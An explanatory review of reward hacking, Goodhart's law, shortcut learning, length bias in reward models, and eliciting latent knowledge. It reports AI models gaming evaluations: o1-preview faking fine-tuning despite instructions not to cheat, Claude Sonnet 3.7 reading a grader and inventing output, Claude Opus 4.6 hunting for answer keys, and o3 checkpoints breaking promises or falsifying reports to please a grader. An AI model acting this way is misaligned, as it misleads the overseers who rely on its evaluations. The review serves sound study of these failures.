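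Verifiers whose errors mostly left the ranking of explanations intact did no harm. One that could not tell certain similar facts apart led to a true quality of 0.844, about as good as the 0.838 from an exact verifier in a comparable run. Padding did damage in all ten repetitions, but the amount of damage varied too much to predict. A reward can evidently be inaccurate but harmless if it correctly ranks the outputs that the policy can reach.

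### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Much of this falls under Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional variant, the measure is the target plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a true reward X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among outputs with a score of s, the average true reward is

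s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. A higher score still means a better output on average, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell, but other kinds can. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, the measure and the target can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

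In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to outputs unlike those for which the measure worked. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly why the gold score fell. The cars on the ramp are another case, and the verifier's trick is close to one. The trick was present from the start, but it was so rare that it hardly affected the correlation.

In the causal variant, the measure correlates with the target but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Waterbirds is another example, since placing a gull against a forest background does not make it a landbird. However, a language model can lengthen its own answers, while the bird classifier fails only when someone else changes the background.

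In the adversarial variant, someone deliberately games the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The bird classifier cannot game anything, though a person could try to fool it by choosing the background.

Shortcuts and exploits can therefore both be causal failures, but the extremal and adversarial variants need something that changes the outputs to raise a score. A classifier can come close to meeting this condition once people act on its predictions. If hospitals had sent asthmatics home because the model rated them as low-risk, asthma would soon have stopped predicting survival. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that almost any algorithm, even one that involves no learning, may face this problem if its use changes its surroundings.

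### Are some unintended cues valid?

An unintended cue can still be useful. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely heavily on texture, and elephant skin is very good evidence of an elephant. If 95 percent of the cows a system will ever encounter are on grass, using the grass as a cue will probably help.

Some evidence seemed to show that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used seven collections of datasets to compare methods designed to cope with new kinds of data, and found that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. Researchers also noticed that models with higher i.i.d. accuracy usually had higher o.o.d. accuracy, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". If models got their high i.i.d. accuracy by relying on misleading cues, one would expect their o.o.d.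 accuracy to be lower.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests themselves produce this pattern. An o.o.d. test can change much of the data and still leave the misleading cue intact. For example, photographs from a new country, taken with different cameras, may still show 95 percent of cows on grass. The researchers derived the conditions a change must meet to reveal that a model relies on such a cue, and accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so good results on those datasets are not evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.

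Averages can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used o.o.d. tests for groups of examples on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test.

Researchers who choose models by their scores on such a test can also entrench a shortcut, because a model that relies on the misleading cue can score highest if the cue still works in the test. Keeping the best of n models is best-of-n sampling, with the test in place of the reward model.

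## Does an exploit require a model of the evaluator?

Best-of-n sampling can select answers that a reward model overrates even though the language model that wrote them has had no contact with the reward model. This is a problem for a common-sense way of telling shortcuts from exploits, which is to ask whether the system has a model of its evaluator, meaning an internal representation of what the evaluator checks or rewards. An agent that games its evaluator seems to have one, while a classifier that detects grass does not. If exploits require such a model, the classifier cannot be doing the same thing as the agent.

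### Exploits by programs that know nothing

The clearest counterexamples come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs with random changes and lets the best-scoring ones produce more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs this way.

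In one set of GenProg experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

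That program was faulty code with some random edits, and no part of it represented the test or the purpose of the files. Deleting the answer key helped its rivals as much as itself. Yet the deletion belongs at the top level of the ladder that Wang and colleagues propose, where models interfere with the evaluation itself. They expect models to reach higher levels as they become more capable, but this program reached the top through a random edit.

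In 1997, students in a University of Texas class entered programs in a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network received only the state of the board as input, so it had no information about its opponents' memory.

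Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. To do so, he had to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test screened for organisms that replicated faster than their parents, so those that stopped replicating passed. They then returned to the population and replicated quickly.

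Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the normal one. Replication rates still rose, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could perform the task later. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

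These organisms came to behave one way during a test and another way afterwards, which looks like a sign of knowing about the test but took only a cue and many generations of selection. Their second trick didn't need a cue. The first was also a shortcut in the ordinary sense, since it relied on inputs that happened to accompany testing and stopped working when Ofria changed them.

### Does a network that takes a shortcut know the intended solution?

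What a system has learned about the task may not always separate exploits from shortcuts. A coding agent that rewrites its tests may have learned what a proper solution looks like, while a network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may have learned nothing about birds. But many networks that take shortcuts have also learned the intended feature.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with a simple procedure. The earlier layers of an image network turn a picture x into a list of numbers called features, h₁(x) to h_k(x). For a choice between two classes, the last layer only has to weigh them up:

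score = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_k h_k(x) + b

The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way on data with a misleading cue. They then replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicted the label. The features stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from information the network already encoded.

| Dataset and misleading cue | Accuracy on the worst group | Average accuracy |
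|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities: gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another: words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments: mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell slightly because they give each group the weight it had in the training data, where the cue usually worked.

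In a harder version of Waterbirds, every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird on land. The network trained on it got only 38.4 percent of the worst group right. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it got 94 percent, almost as high as a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognize birds beforehand. But the researchers found something similar in networks without pretraining. They put a handwritten digit above a picture of a coat or a dress, always pairing the same digit with the same garment. The network relied so heavily on the digit that when the pairing changed, it got every picture in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, it could still identify the garment with high accuracy.

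Recovery was weaker when the lower picture was a car or a truck and the digit always matched it, which is close to the pairing Shah, Tamuly and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that fitting the new classifier to features from every layer gave better results. Networks evidently vary in how much of the intended solution they keep, but a network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned something better.

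A network can encode the intended feature without representing that it is the intended one. The Waterbirds network had features for both bird and background, but its training data did little to indicate which was intended. The researchers supplied that information when they chose the examples for the new last layer. A language model can get the same information from a sentence.

### Cheating against instructions

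*Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a task that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave to OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, it rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add a little random noise to the copy's parameters, so that it would look as if fine-tuning had taken place.

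METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes such cheating to misalignment, arguing that the models know users would not want it and do it anyway. Rogero reprints METR's results for one task with several prompts. The model cheated 80 percent of the time with the original prompt, and just as often when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70 percent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

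The star-and-moon network had no information indicating that people wanted it to classify by shape. This model had the equivalent information in its prompt, but it made little difference. The model is unlikely to have misjudged which methods counted as cheating, because it added noise to simulate work it had not done.

None of this shows why a model cheats. It may be trying to satisfy whatever scores its work, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a speculation that reinforcement learning with sound rewards made models persistent, and that this persistence led them to cheat when they got stuck. A persistent model might cheat without thinking about a grader. It would know what the user wanted, but that is different from having a model of the evaluator.

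### What a model of the evaluator adds

A policy with such a model could exploit its evaluator much more selectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes situational awareness as the ability to apply knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing what to do. For a language model, this might include knowledge of what its supervisors are looking for and how people probably trained it. The Lego arm flipped its brick in full view, but in situationally aware reward hacking, a policy behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the feedback only when it predicts that nobody will notice.

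The paper calls Ofria's organisms a precursor. They were selective, but they relied on a single cue that had been present for many generations, and they lost the trick when he changed that cue. A situationally aware policy could use general knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar test.

An agent with a model of the evaluator could also work out an exploit before trying it, whereas an agent like the Lego arm has to stumble on a trick before training can reinforce it. In one experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise a set of articles, one of which was missing. The model opened the file containing the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article in the right format.

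A model of the evaluator makes new exploits possible. In tests by Anthropic that Rogero describes, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answer key online. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times.

### Do models side with the grader?

A model's stated reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is acting on beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its output. The model may act on such beliefs without mentioning them, or mention them without acting on them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed.

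1. They chose a coding habit with two acceptable options. For example, a Python programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or add items one at a time in a for-loop.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. They added as many documents in which a second authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops.
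3. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate of comprehensions when the grader G prefers them and the other authority D does not, and R(G_¬f, D_f) the rate when the preferences are swapped. The measure is

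gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to follow the other authority. A model that ignores both should have a gap near zero. For most comparisons, the researchers replaced each rate R with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent cannot move much further.

The documents described what each authority wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers could have put the preferences in the prompt instead, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

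The researchers added a second authority because their first design, which gave models only one authority's preference, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might assume that users like whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences rules out the explanation that a model follows one only because it assumes the other agrees.

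To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did worse with the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect this version had not learned its preference well, since the original model already favoured the grader.

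They then tested four checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever authority opposed it. The gap between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

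Comprehensions and for-loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model needed a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set swapped the two preferences.

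| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader rewarded. It had broken promises at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents had not taught it to do so. Its behavior changed more when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its word, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, and the gap between conditions was again small early in training and large later.

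The evidence has several limitations. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The models did not always recall the documents while working, so a small gap may mean that they had not learned them well. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that the extra training changed only the intended beliefs, and did not check this broadly on unrelated tasks. Differences between the sets of documents could also favour one authority, though they would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

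### A model of the evaluator without an exploit

The coding-style tests showed sensitivity to the grader where there was nothing to exploit, because a program that writes a list in the grader's preferred style still does what the user asked. Conversely, a model can exploit its training signal without ever reasoning about how anyone computes its reward. The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip".

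Reasoning about graders can also increase without much successful cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model is given. The post, written for OpenAI, reports that such reasoning became more common during o3's capabilities training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, which is sceptical about some of the examples, quotes a passage reporting a very low rate of successful reward hacking over the same period.

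Learning to exploit a reward may still encourage a model to attend to its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks where they could obtain the reward by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared both with the original models. On short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something more general than that trick.

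### Three grades of dependence on the evaluator

These cases suggest three grades, which differ in what would change the system's behaviour.

A system that exploits a training signal may have no representation of the evaluator. Its behaviour scores well, but nothing it could observe about the evaluator would change what it does. A second kind of system has learned a pattern in what scores well, and responds to a familiar cue from the evaluator or the test. A third kind reasons about the evaluator, whether or not it writes the reasoning down, and can change its behaviour when it learns something new about what the evaluator rewards.

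| Grade | Exploits | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| No representation | The Lego arm; the program that deleted the target files | Detecting grass instead of cows; recognising hospitals instead of pneumonia |
| Learned regularity | Organisms that stopped replicating when they received the test inputs | Networks that used the order of the mushrooms |
| Reasoning about the evaluator | Claude Sonnet 3.7's made-up summary | None of the earlier cases |

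Clever Hans belongs in the second grade because he watched the questioner for a movement he had learned to recognise. The networks that relied on the alternating order of the mushrooms also belong there. Lehman and colleagues report that these networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The robot hand is harder to place. It would belong in the second grade if it followed the camera to a new position, and in the first if it did not.

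A flattering chatbot could be in either of the last two grades. It may have learned that agreeing with a user's stated opinion tends to score well, or it may work out what a particular grader would like. The two cases would look the same until someone gave the chatbot new information about the grader, which is roughly what the contrastive documents did.

The boundary below the second grade is also unclear. The critic in the CoinRun experiment had learned something about what scores well, but the grades describe what the policy responds to when it acts.

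The first two grades contain both shortcuts and exploits, so having a model of the evaluator cannot be what distinguishes them. The third grade contains only exploits so far, but this may be because most systems in the shortcut literature are image classifiers, which do not represent a grader. A language model trained on labels might learn to predict its labellers' mistakes, which would be a shortcut in the third grade.

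### When two kinds of reward hacking merge

A model in the third grade also blurs the line between misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the two nearly merge only in a reward-seeking model. Suppose a model infers during training how its reward is calculated, and aims for a high one. Getting a high reward is then a task, with the reward function as its test. If the model flatters people because it has inferred that flattery is an easy way to score, it is both exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task. This differs from ordinary task gaming only in that nobody gave the model the task in words.

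The post adds that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had yet observed a reward-seeking model. The 2026 results make this hard to maintain if reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues define it. The late o3 checkpoint acted on such beliefs consistently enough to keep or break its promises depending on what it thought the grader rewarded. They also summarise evidence from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from others. When Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The blog post calls this evidence of grader awareness rather than a direct measurement of reward-seeking.

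But *Confusion around the term reward hacking* applies a stricter standard, under which a reward-seeking model must care about reward for its own sake. The o3 experiment cannot identify such a model, because a model might also follow the grader to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise reports signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking, but warns that closely related motivations are at least as plausible. By this standard, the claim that nobody has observed a reward-seeking model may still be true.

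The stricter standard hardly matters to whether shortcuts and exploits are the same phenomenon. A model that works out what its grader rewards and supplies it is gaming an inferred task, whatever it ultimately wants the reward for. The closest example is the version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research trained, which exploited a faulty reward by editing test files. Its behaviour afterwards depended heavily on what it believed a grader wanted. Nobody has shown that such beliefs led it to edit the files, since its sensitivity to them might have been a by-product of the training.

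Even in a reward-seeking model, dataset shortcuts and exploits of the training signal would not be entirely the same phenomenon, because the model could still learn some rewarded habits without modeling its evaluator. For example, OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality made its models mention goblins. A similar reward could give a reward-seeking model the same habit without the model working out that its grader gave higher scores for mentioning them.

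## What happens when the evaluator is itself a trained model?

The goblin habit came from a reward model. A reward model is itself a trained network, so it can take shortcuts as any classifier can, and those shortcuts may lead to exploits. If the answers that people preferred happen to share some surface trait, the reward model may learn a dataset shortcut and score the trait. A policy trained against the reward model then exploits this shortcut, producing more of the trait because it earns reward.

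The first step is ordinary classification, with a pair of answers as the input and people's preference as the label.

### Longer answers

Length is the classic example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it from the labels to the finished policy, using three sets of preferences and Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, users' votes on a technical question site decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with a prompt that made one of them worse.

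| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, among answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens (word fragments) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward that did not come from length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

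Length was a weak cue in the labels. Someone who always picked the longer WebGPT answer would have agreed with the human judges only slightly more often than a coin would. Yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. (A rate of agreement and a correlation are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large.)

Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason when they tracked each pair of answers through several rounds of training. On most pairs, the reward models never became confident either way. The pairs the models learned easily were mostly ones in which the longer answer was preferred, and when the models were confidently wrong, they had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Quality seems to have been hard to learn from these data and length easy, as one would expect from simplicity bias.

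Balancing the data did not reliably remove the correlation between length and reward. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences was then just 52.6 percent, so it had learned little besides length. Stack gave the best result, with almost no correlation and an accuracy of 61.9 percent.

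To see how much of the reward gain came from longer answers, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. This estimate is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, still only 15 percent of the gain did not come from length. On Stack, answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by lengthening them.

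The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length L:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

Language models standing in for human judges chose the answers trained for length over the original model's answers 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. The figures for policies trained with the real reward models were 58, 58 and 63 percent. By this measure, training for length alone worked about as well as training with the reward models.

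The simulated judges may have been biased toward longer answers too, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation. They also tested the longest of eight answers from the original model. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than those from the policy trained for length, but the judges chose them over ordinary answers only 48 and 52 percent of the time, respectively. Training for length apparently made the answers better as well as longer.

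### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to a classifier that scores them, helps explain how rewarding the wrong feature can produce better answers. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants learn this and contribute more. The company ends up with better applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if good programmers merely tend to contribute.

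In the theory, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the classifier's score and c is the cost of the change. Let Y be what the company really cares about. The improvement that the classifier brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt] − E[Y before]

Miller and colleagues say that a classifier incentivises improvement if people's responses to it raise the true outcome on average, and gaming otherwise. Changing a feature can change the outcome only if the feature is one of its causes, so people can improve only by changing causal features.

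It is tempting to conclude that a classifier based on a non-causal feature always encourages gaming, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. Call X practice, Y skill and Z a test score, with

Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise

The classifier looks only at the test score, which does not cause skill. If people change their practice by a and their score by b, they pay

½ (C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1

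The best response is to change practice by −C₁₂ and the score by C₁₁, so skill rises by −C₁₂. If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0, people raise their scores by 1, perhaps by learning tricks for the test, and their skill stays the same. If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are instead 1.25 and C₁₂ is −0.75, raising the score is easier when people also practise, so they practise 0.75 more and their skill rises by 0.75. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much effort the changes take.

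Training a policy also balances its score against a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may explain the results of the length experiment. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty, policies trained for length wrote even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but the judges preferred those answers only 53 and 51 percent of the time, down from 56 and 64. On Stack, removing the penalty made almost no difference. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, because the original model would rarely write it, so the policy learns to lengthen its answers with more description instead. This hypothesis would explain why the same non-causal reward produced improvement in one setting and little in another.

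The main theorem of Miller and colleagues considers a designer who knows which variables are directly connected but not which is the cause and which the effect. If the designer has a procedure that takes data and costs and either returns a classifier that incentivises improvement or reports that none exists, they can find the direction of every connection by using the procedure once per connection.

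For contributions and skill, the proof goes roughly as follows. Make skill the target, let people change their contributions for free, and make every other change too expensive. If contributions cause skill, some classifier will bring about improvement, and the procedure must find one. If skill causes contributions, no classifier can, and the procedure must report failure. Either way, its answer reveals the direction. (The theorem assumes that people can always change a causal feature in some way that improves the outcome on average.)

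Designers generally cannot learn these directions from observational data alone, such as a record of past applicants, so they need experiments or some other source of causal knowledge to find good incentives reliably. Much earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that the true outcome never changes when people adapt. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption, so its learning method must predict both how people will change their features and how those changes will affect the outcome.

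### Reward models that try to ignore length

Recent work on reward models has tried to separate causes from correlates. The aim is usually invariance, meaning the reward should stay the same when only a non-causal feature, such as length, changes.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the idea in a simulation. A hidden variable affects both the quality of an answer and its length, but length itself has no effect on people's preferences. An ordinary regression that predicts preference from estimated quality and length still gives length a weight of about 0.53. A policy can therefore gain about 1.06 in reward by making an answer two units longer without improving it. When the researchers first removed the part of quality and preference that length could predict, the weight fell to about zero. This worked partly because they already knew to suspect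 length.

Methods for real reward models also need outside knowledge. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides these methods into two groups. Some weaken the influence of misleading features. For example, RRM (2025) adds training examples that contradict the usual pattern. Others strengthen the features that ought to matter, such as CROME (2025), which alters those features to create new training examples. Both approaches require someone or something to decide which features ought to matter.

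*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a method, CausalRM, that is meant to work without naming the misleading features in advance, since nobody can list every trait a policy might exploit. CausalRM splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts, z_c and z_nc, which are meant to hold the causal and non-causal information. Only z_c affects the reward. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from z_nc, and the description is trained to make this predictor fail. A further term requires the two parts together to preserve the original description, so the network cannot simply discard information.

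The researchers tested CausalRM on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models. They report more accurate reward models, better policies after reinforcement learning, and rewards that depended less on length and flattery.

These useful results do not show that z_c contains only causes. CausalRM uses the same preference labels as an ordinary reward model to learn what belongs in each part, and it pushes whatever predicts those labels, including length, out of z_nc. It also limits how much information z_c can carry, which may exclude a weak spurious cue, but a strong one could still be mistaken for a cause. The theorem about incentives gives a general reason for caution, because it implies that causal knowledge must have a source.

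The researchers designed the simulation so that length had no effect on preferences, but real judges may approve of an answer partly because it is long. Length would then cause approval without making the answer better, and even a perfect causal model of approval would reward it.

### The robot and its goal images

Robots provide a more visible example of a trained evaluator failing. Programming a reward for a robot that sees only camera images is difficult, so researchers sometimes train a classifier to tell images of the finished task from other images, and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm instead moved in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was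 not on the marker.

Singh attributes this to the classifier not having been trained on failures of this kind. Its labels could all have been correct, so the classifier's problem was narrow data, as with the wolves in the snow. The arm, however, received incorrect feedback, as the Lego agent did, because a failed attempt earned the highest possible score. The distinction between narrow data and incorrect feedback still holds for each network separately, but narrow data in the evaluator's training can cause incorrect feedback in the policy's.

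The classifier may not have learned a shortcut, since a network can also give an arbitrary answer to an image unlike any it was trained on. Length did predict which answer people preferred, but Singh does not identify anything in the goal images that resembled the arm's odd position. *SERL* (2024), which describes a software suite for robot learning, calls states that fool such a classifier "adversarial". An exploit may therefore need only a gap in the evaluator's training, even if the evaluator has learned no misleading cue.

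Training also pushes the model towards outputs that the evaluator misjudges, much as it led the simulated hand to positions that misled the people watching. A similar process probably explains the over-optimisation curves for language models.

Singh's remedy, called VICE, makes use of this search. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise the current classifier's reward.
2. Retrain the classifier, with the user's goal images as successes and the images that the policy has just produced as failures.

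If the arm reaches a position that the classifier mistakes for success, that position becomes an example of failure in the next round. This continues until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's images from the user's. *SERL* uses the same approach and compares it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to detect them.

The method labels everything the policy does as failure, so some labels become false once the arm starts to succeed. The goal images counteract this because they show success and are always labeled correctly. They also provide a standard that neither network can change, which may help prevent the shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues warn about.

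VICE needed thousands of goal images. In a later version, the robot also chose some of its own images and asked a person whether they showed success. With about 80 goal images and 25 to 75 answers, it learned tasks such as putting a book on a shelf in one to four hours of practice. The method depends on a person being able to see whether the book is on the shelf.

### Predicting the truth or predicting the judge

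Suppose people cannot always tell whether the task is done. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people.

Some plans would put a fake diamond in the vault or tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine although the diamond was gone. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering in some way. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

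The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and to label each case with what they say. At least two rules fit these labels:

- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's internal state that corresponds to the diamond and reports where the diamond is.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and reports that.

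The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right. Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera so well that no person could tell. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

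The human simulator fits the labels at least as well because human beliefs are what produced them. Let ε be the share of training questions that people answer wrongly, and count a loss of 1 for each answer that differs from its label. If both rules work perfectly, the average losses are

L(human simulator) = 0

L(direct translator) = ε

The human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss if people make no mistakes. Otherwise, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly where people were wrong.

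A preference for simple functions could still favour honesty. If c measures how complex a rule is and λ how strongly training penalises complexity, the direct translator wins when

λ [ c(human simulator) − c(direct translator) ] > ε

So the honest rule must be simpler by enough to outweigh the labelling mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think that careful labelling could make the error rate, ε, very small. For example, a second AI could point out how the labeller might be wrong, and training could penalise only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative. They say an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter.

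They are less sure that the honest rule is simpler. It seems simpler at first, because the direct translator only needs to know how the predictor represents a few human concepts, such as "diamond", while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world.

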